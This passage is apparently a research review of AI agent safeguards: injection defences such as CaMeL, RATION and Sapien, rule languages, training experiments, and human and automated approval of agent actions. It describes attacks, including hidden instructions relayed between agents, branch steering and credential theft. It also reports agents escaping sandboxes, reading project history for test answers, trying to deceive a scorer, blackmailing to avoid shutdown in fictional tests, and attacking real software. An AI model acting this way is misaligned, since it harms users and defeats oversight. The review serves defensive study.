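|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 86.0% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 38.7% / 80.7% |
| Tool filter | 3.4% / 34.5% | 0% / 0% | 11.2% / 29.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.2% / 0% | 28.4% / 68.7% |
| RATION | 0% / 83.6% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but halved the number of completed tasks. On AgentDyn, which includes tasks where the agent must change its plans as it learns more, CaMeL completed none. On DTap, which has more varied attacks, more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. CaMeL fixes which tools the agent may call, but an attacker can still influence the data that goes into those calls, which may explain some of the successful attacks.

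CaMeL looks worse in these results than in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which credits it with stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Part of the difference probably comes from the model that writes the plan, since Du and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks, where it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop in completion rate should therefore keep shrinking as models improve, at least for work that an agent can plan in advance.

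RATION leaves the agent free to change its plans. Before the task begins, a model extracts any explicit limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment, and RATION blocks calls that break them. It also limits the number of tool calls and the amount of text processed, based on past runs of similar tasks. If the agent exceeds what 95% of those runs needed, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. These usage limits catch some harm that builds up gradually. For example, an agent might have permission to restart a service, but a hidden instruction could make it do so repeatedly until nobody can use the service.

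Du and colleagues designed RATION themselves and had to rebuild some of the rival defences, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. When they tailored attacks to RATION on one part of DTap, the attacks succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the standard ones. Most of the successful tailored attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are genuine. Restoring the genuine descriptions before each run cut the success rate to about 1%.

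#### When agents pass data to one another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. Peters-Gill et al. asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the records as untrusted data, but then included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinating agent's requests as its user's instructions, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

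Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra protection lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

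#### When the agent works by looking at a screen

Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a plan with branches for whatever might appear. Even so, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the protection.

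An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, for example, an advertisement can imitate one to get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Policies on tool calls don't help much here, because the same click might close a notice on one screen and delete a file on another.

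#### When the user passes on the attack

CaMeL and RATION also depend on the user's request being genuine. During an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the colleague ran it in Claude Code. One step was to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did this in 24 of 25 trials. A planning model might well have included that step in its program, since it came with the user's request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing connection.

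### Writing the rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for runtime policies. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money. When the agent is about to make a transfer and the recipient isn't a family member, the software pauses and asks the user. A similar rule for the sales agent might read:

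```
rule @inspect_report_email
trigger SendEmail
check !is_company_address
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Instead of asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination is the weakest of these options because models tend to treat their own mistakes as correct.

With handwritten rules, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents in tests, and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. The checks took milliseconds. But the tests covered known types of hazard, and a company has to identify the hazards of its own agents. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since surpassed, write rules for the robots. About 96% of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

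Rules can also refer to earlier steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a formal logic of time to express requirements such as "an irreversible action on any object requires a prior approval for that object". Under this rule, permission to delete one file would not cover another. Such rules depend on the record of what the agent has done, and an attacker may be able to write to parts of it.

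Fixed rules suit an agent with one job better than a general assistant. An assistant should be able to send money when its user asks it to refund someone, but not when she asks it to summarize her inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore have a model write a new policy for each task. This model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so hidden instructions in an email can't influence the policy. For the refund, the policy might require the agent to list recent transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount appear in that list.

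Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies under harsh conditions. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy would permit any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools, also written for each task. The ranges show results with four different models:

| Test | Attacks blocked by a list of permitted tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
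|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, mostly short tasks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 20 longer tasks | 22.5–35% | 62.5–85% |

The gap is much larger on Toolathlon because those attacks misuse tools that the task requires, much as the sales agent could misuse its access to the database and email. This supports Kaptein and colleagues' case for path-dependent rules, although Sapien permits or refuses each call instead of scoring it. The agents completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one (43 compared with 45 out of 80 attempts on the longer tasks). But with one of the models, the average time across all 108 Toolathlon tasks rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

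More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to block concerned the meaning of what the agent read or wrote. In one Toolathlon task, the agent had to compile interview feedback, and the attacker aimed to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. A rule can ensure that the agent writes to the right file, but not that the content is true. Sapien can use another model to judge the content, though Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

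### Requiring outside evidence before irreversible acts

Some actions are safe only if certain facts hold, and those facts may not appear in the agent's path. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, gives the example of prescribing a controlled drug. The tool call may look normal even if nobody has checked whether the drug interacts with the patient's other medicines.

Institutions deal with this by requiring evidence from independent sources at the point of action, and Salfeld-Nebgen proposes the same for AI agents. The agent has no power to carry out the high-risk action itself. Instead:

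1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central service gives that request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements, or attestations, from independent systems. For the prescription, these are the patient's records, a service that checks drug interactions, and the licensing authority.
3. The central service checks each signature, and checks that each statement carries the right number and hasn't expired. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts.
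4. If the rule is satisfied, the service carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The agent can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the other systems' signing keys, and it can't reuse an old statement because its number would be wrong.

Replit's database deletion suggests how rules outside the model could help. Before allowing the deletion, the service could have required one system to confirm that no freeze was in force and another to confirm that a working backup existed. The freeze would then have blocked the deletion, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

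Salfeld-Nebgen has built a demonstration but reports no experiment, and acknowledges several weaknesses. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions need evidence. A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. A fact can also change between the check and the action, a risk that short expiry times reduce but don't remove. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of actions that each meet the requirements. Collecting the evidence takes time, so the method suits a few serious actions better than hundreds of routine ones.

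### Cases nobody foresaw

Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that "nobody thought to write down". Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

A company can list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Omissions from the list then block useful work instead of permitting harm. In one of Sapien's tests, a policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury", so the policy blocked a legitimate action. On the longer tasks, agents found an acceptable alternative within one retry after 84% of refusals. On the shorter ones, a permitted call followed only 31% of refused calls, mostly because the policy had blocked the action the task required.

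Vague requests make it harder to write a narrow list. If a user says "reply to Bob" and there are two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. On banking tasks in *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, compared with 13.9% when the request specified everything.

Defences against attackers don't necessarily stop an agent that oversteps on its own. Du and colleagues gave agents a web address that led to a missing page. In 83% of runs without a defence, the agent did something unsafe, such as trying other pages that nobody had asked it to open. The RATION defence prevented this in every run, but with six other defences, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 25% to 75%.

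### Data with the wrong label

Suppose someone labelled the customer accounts 1 instead of 3. The leak policy would then give 1/5 = 0.2, and the total would be

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$$

This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the policy engine, working as designed, would let the email to the consultant go out without anyone looking at it.

Labels can also get lost. If the agent copies the accounts into a new spreadsheet and a second agent reads it, the second agent's score stays low unless the label moves with the data. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the highest label should pass back from one agent to another, but they leave open what else should be passed. CaMeL tracks the origin of each value automatically, which is more precise than scoring everything the agent has read. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that its interpreter can treat a value as trusted when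 it depends on untrusted data.

### Agents that write code

An agent that can write code could carry out the whole leak with one script that reads the accounts and uploads them to a website. The policy engine would record a single step, "run code", and a rule about emails would never apply. Kaptein and colleagues call this an open problem. They suggest running the code in an environment that exposes each operation to the policy engine as a separate step.

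Tiffany and colleagues avoided most of the problem by denying agents the general tool for running Python and restricting which terminal commands they could use. They point out that it's easy to write rules for a narrow tool, such as "send this amount to this person", but not for one that can run any program. But a coding agent can't do its job with narrow tools alone.

Such agents have to run in a sandbox that limits what they can do. A script that can't reach the network or any credentials can't upload the accounts, however it is written. Path-dependent rules can then govern the few approved ways to send data out of the sandbox, such as the email tool. This works only if the sandbox is secure, and OpenAI's test agents got onto the internet from sandboxes with no direct connection to it.

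Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't study the rules and plan around them, for instance by splitting a prohibited action into steps that each score low. In March 2026, they called this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. That July, the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for a way to deceive the scorer they believed was checking them, so developers can no longer rely on the assumption for the most capable models.

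## Can an agent be trained to keep within its limits?

Training can make an agent much more likely to keep within its limits, even in situations unlike any in its training, but can't yet guarantee it. Developers use training because rules outside the model cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. A sales manager might block email to outside addresses but forget about shared folders, and her agent could then put the customer accounts in a folder that an outside consultant can open. An agent that understood why the email rule exists would see that sharing the accounts this way defeats the rule's purpose.

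In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling its options. Sandboxes and policy engines limit an agent's options, while training is meant to change which of the available options it tends to choose. Carlsmith wants good behaviour to hold even in situations where an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test an AI in those situations, so its good behaviour has to carry over from situations they can test, which researchers call generalisation.

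### Changing the weights or changing the context

An agent's next action depends on its weights and its context, so a developer can put a rule into either. Training changes the weights, and there are several ways to train an agent not to share customer accounts with outsiders:

- **Examples.** Developers collect transcripts in which an assistant declines to share the accounts, and train the model to produce similar text. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
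- **Written principles.** The model trains on documents that describe the rule and the reasons for it, much as it learned facts from its original training text.
- **Reward.** The model attempts tasks, a grader scores its behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Alternatively, the harness can put the rules into the context and instruct the agent to check each action against them first. This takes few resources, and a company can change a rule without retraining the model. But whether the agent checks its actions, and does so properly, still depends on the model.

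### A reasoning step before each action

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose such a check, modelled on how employees pause to consider workplace rules. They call it the pre-action governance reasoning loop:

1. The agent identifies the action it intends to take.
2. It reviews the rules that apply, which software has already placed in its context. Some cover every agent, and others cover one workflow, one agent or a temporary situation such as an audit. If two rules conflict, the more general one wins.
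3. It reasons in writing about whether the action complies.
4. It then proceeds, changes the action and checks again, or passes the decision to a person. Irreversible actions and unclear cases should go to a person.

The harness logs each pass through the loop. Bandara and colleagues tested the method on a group of agents that manage a supermarket chain's supplies, using seven rules and four scenarios. They ran each scenario ten times with different wording.

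| What the agent intended to do | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Submit a $45,000 order, when orders above $10,000 need approval | Ask a person | 9 of 10 |
| Contact an unregistered supplier, after a manipulative request | Switch to a registered supplier | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Ask a person | 10 of 10 |

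The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs (95%), and the check added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. Bandara and colleagues also report perfect "escalation precision", because the agents were right to ask a person all 19 times they did so. But the agents failed to ask in one of the 20 runs where they should have, and precision doesn't count such misses. With only 20 of these runs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

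In both wrong runs, the agent had the right rules and recognised the conflict, but reasoned to the wrong conclusion. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the order with the $10,000 limit or looked up the supplier in the register, but the experiment included no such code.

Bandara and colleagues argue that the supplier scenario shows an agent applying a rule's purpose to a case the rule's wording didn't cover. This seems wrong, because the rule was to contact only suppliers in the register, and that wording covers a supplier who wasn't in it. The experiment shows that agents can usually follow a short list of clear rules, but it doesn't test whether they can extend those rules to new cases.

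The paper also relies on psychological research finding that people follow internalised rules more reliably than rules enforced by surveillance. But it concedes that a language model rereads its rules in each session and does not internalise them as people do. If the analogy applies to AI at all, it applies better to training than to rules read in a session.

### Training that carried over and training that didn't

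*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes acted unethically to pursue a goal in fictional tests. In one test, an agent handling a company's email learned that it was about to be shut down and that the employee responsible was having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The other two tests offered chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time across the three tests.

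The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and human oversight, and deleted that instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant explained why the unethical option was wrong instead of just ignoring it, and training on them worked much better.

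| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount, in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The bottom row shows the most surprising result. In that training, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, with no tools and no threat to itself. This training still matched the best result from training on near-copies of the tests, with about 1/28 of the data. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the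 rate was 19%.

Training on situations like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice-trained model did best on these audits overall. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Narrow training can therefore do harm, because much of the misbehaviour remains but the tests no longer reveal it.

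Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's original safety training failed mainly because nearly all of it consisted of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar agent task, they suggest, the model fell back on expectations from the text it was first trained on, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

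They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit survived later reinforcement learning focused on avoiding harm. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* reports that adding favourable writing about AI to a model's original training text had a similar effect, and that adding it only during the last 10% of that training gave most of the benefit.

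### Do reasons work better than more rules?

A company writing rules for its agents could explain each rule or add more detailed ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method trains a model on documents about its rules before showing it examples of good behaviour.

In a toy experiment, the reasons documents gave for some preferences determined what a small model learned from examples of them. One copy of the model was first trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things. Another copy's documents said the same preferences reflected pro-American values. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences. The first went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

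In tests where an email agent could do harm to avoid being replaced, the combined method cut the rate of harmful choices from 68% to 5% in one open model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. The gap may close with enough training, since the second model's rate approached zero with or without the documents when it was trained on many more examples.

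Li and colleagues then wrote three versions of the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the explanations. Both longer versions reduced harmful choices, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

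This supports the idea that reasons help a model apply its rules properly. It doesn't show that detailed rules are useless, and a developer can provide both.

### Rewarding good behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested reward-based training at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with training on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training instead.

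The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. One improvement was in honesty about tool use, although the added training had not targeted tool use.

Another model received the extra training only in conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a large improvement but still a poor score. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used their mixed set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they examined. The benefit evidently came from what they rewarded rather than from the topics of the conversations.

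### How far training generalises

These results are in some tension with a judgement from inside Anthropic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Alignment and distrust*). He is concerned that more capable models work with more abstract ideas in settings further from their training.

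Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that generalised after trying others that did not, including their first attempt. Their tests cover a few kinds of temptation, on models that Anthropic has since replaced. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

Behaviour outside those tests has been less reassuring. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during AISI's hacking test. Anthropic reviewed four other break-ins by Claude models and found "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Giving good advice in a dilemma may not prepare a model for hours of work on a problem it can't solve.

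Better training methods may come quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training fixes for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers and also worked on a new benchmark, in audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes that the study didn't test whether the fixes last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make capable agents.

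### Teaching an agent to ask

A trained agent could handle some unforeseen cases by asking a person, if it recognises them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain (2026)* points out that developers mainly train language models to answer questions, not to judge when to ask one. It proposes valuing a question by how far the answer moves the model's belief towards what the user wants.

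Suppose the manager asks for "customer numbers" and the agent thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't want to include customers who left in August. If it asks her and her answer raises its belief in the correct reading from 50% to 95%, the gain is 45 percentage points. Asking about the spreadsheet's font would produce no gain. Developers can calculate the gain during training because they know the correct reading, but in real use the agent has to predict whether asking will help.

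The reliability of that prediction depends on the agent's calibration. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the actions it rates 80% likely to be right turn out to be right. Suppose the manager wants the agent to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, and 40 of its 100 decisions are ambiguous enough that it would get only 70% of them right. A calibrated agent asks about all 40, while an agent that reports 92% confidence in them asks about none and gets 12 wrong. Telling the second agent more firmly to ask when unsure won't help, because its reported confidence is already above the 90% threshold.

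The results so far are discouraging. Kaddour and colleagues tested reviewers that proved overconfident, and a rule to ask a person whenever the estimate fell below 70% would have missed 72% of the failures. Hathidara's training greatly reduced overconfidence in a small agent, but the tests used simple simulated environments.

A single confidence score also mixes different kinds of doubt. The agent may be unsure what the manager wants, which she can tell it, or whether its code works, which she probably can't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents (2026)* has an agent report separate uncertainty scores at every step. Some of its test tasks are labeled to show whether the instructions are incomplete, so researchers can check whether the agent reports doubt when information is missing.

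An agent can also fail by asking too many questions, since a manager who gets 50 a day will stop reading them carefully. Jagadeesh and colleagues test for unnecessary clarification for this or a similar reason. They also found that recent models are still relatively weak at being open to correction and transparent about their own reasoning.

### Inside or outside?

Bandara and colleagues argue that external rule systems work well in the situations their rules were written for but cannot cover those the rule writers didn't anticipate. Tests of Sapien, one such system, lend this some support, because most of the attacks it missed concerned the meaning of what an agent read or wrote.

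Defenders of external rules can reply that an agent may understand a rule and still break it, since Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it could say that attacking was harmful. An agent that checks its own actions may also repeat its original misunderstanding, and a prompt injection that misleads the agent can mislead its check too. A block on outgoing connections still works when the agent disobeys, misunderstands or is misled.

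Bandara and colleagues also recommend adding a fixed external layer wherever a rule must hold every time, so the remaining disagreement is only about how much protection training adds where the external rules don't apply. Suppose there are 100 opportunities to do harm, and the rules block the 80 that their writers foresaw. Agent A avoids harm 95% of the time in all cases, while Agent B avoids it 99% of the time in the foreseen cases but only half the time in the others.

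| Harmful actions that get through, out of 100 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| External rules only, if the agent takes every opportunity | 20 | 20 |
| Training only | 5 | about 11 |
| Both | 1 | 10 |

With both protections, A does a tenth as much harm as B. Yet B would score higher on a test of foreseen cases, with 99% against A's 95%. Good behaviour in cases nobody wrote a rule or a test for matters most, and it is the hardest quality to measure.

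An experiment could get closer to measuring it by giving the same tasks to four versions of one agent: one with no added governance, one with training or a reasoning step, one with external rules, and one with both. One team would write the rules, and a second would devise the cases independently. Some cases should clearly fall under a rule, and some should violate a rule's purpose but not its wording. Others should violate the wording but serve the purpose, to reveal needless refusals. In many cases, the harmful route should be the easiest way to finish the task, since trained agents have failed under those conditions.

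If the trained agent did no better than the ungoverned one in cases outside the rules' wording, the argument for internal governance would be far weaker. If it did much better in those cases, even under pressure and with hidden instructions in its files, a company could reasonably let it act in situations its rules don't cover. Kutasov et al. and Li et al. have tested trained models in unfamiliar situations, but without external rules for comparison. Bandara et al. tested only cases that their rules covered.

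## Does human approval of an agent's actions work?

Approving an agent's actions one at a time protects people much less than it seems to. In experiments, reviewers approved from a quarter to more than four-fifths of the harmful actions they saw, depending on what information they had and how the test worked. Other safeguards rely on human approval too, so they help only when the person judges well. For example, a policy engine that can't determine whether an email is safe passes the question to a person, and a well-trained agent asks when it is unsure.

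### What a reviewer needs to know

When the sales agent tries to email its report, an approval gate works like this:

1. The model produces a tool call, and the harness checks whether that kind of action needs approval.
2. If it does, the harness holds the call and shows the reviewer a description of it.
3. The reviewer allows or refuses the call.
4. The harness either runs the call or adds the refusal to the agent's context, and the model chooses its next action from there.

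The gate has to release exactly the call that the reviewer saw. If the agent can swap the attachment after the manager clicks "allow", she hasn't approved what it sends. The description she reads should come from the harness's records rather than from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also describe the action wrongly.

An accurate description of an action may not be enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved, the tool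 is permitted and the file name is ordinary. To refuse it, the reviewer has to remember what the user ruled out and know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much this information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
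|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fullest screens greatly reduced approvals of harmful requests, but decisions took about twice as long. The last screen only put together relevant facts already in the log, showing that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. That seems to help, though the difference from the plain log is small and could be due to chance. People still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests in a test where half of all requests were harmful. A manager whose agent is nearly always right would presumably be less suspicious.

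The consequence screen relies on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software detected 89% of violations. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions by itself, one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. So a company that can build a very good approval screen may not need a person to make many of the approval decisions.

### How people use approval prompts

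Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

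Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead step in when something goes wrong. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since interruptions nearly doubled but 91% of turns still went uninterrupted. The reasons for interrupting also don't clearly relate to safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

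People also supervise complex work less closely than simple work. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical. These figures are rough, because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic can't see whether a customer reviews the work later.

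By August the habit of approving was even clearer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance. Many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program.

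A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that many were fine. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work. They evidently do read and object when asked once about the whole job, though many of those objections may have been about the approach rather than danger. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, somebody has to plant some among the requests they review.

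### Automatic review in place of a person

Anthropic did so while preparing to replace the prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have run in "auto mode" by default, in which a second model decides whether risky actions go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains an earlier version:

1. Reading files and editing inside the project go ahead without review, because they change nothing or are easy to reverse.
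2. For anything else, a reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking.
3. If it says block, the model looks again and reasons about the case before deciding.
4. If it still says block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. This only partly solves the problem of having a model review a similar model, because both may still miss the same things.

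In tests of that version, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

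To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in a practice environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports the totals, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
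|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. They also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working on someone else's practice project and had nothing to lose. A programmer working on her own company's database would probably do better. But she would have to do more than six times better to match auto mode on these commands, and that is a lot to expect of someone answering her sixtieth prompt.

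The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

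Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewing model with invented cases, and the model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, another testing firm, tried 720 prompt injections on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because only 0.09% of injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

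Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons. It says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and that the mode makes it practical to leave its newer models running for hours. It also designed the system, arranged the tests and published the results. This doesn't erase the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but an independent replication with people working on their own projects would be useful. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

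### Rules that people write for themselves

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with the other two approaches. The study analysed data from 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

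One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the group for approval. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | User-written rules |
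|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

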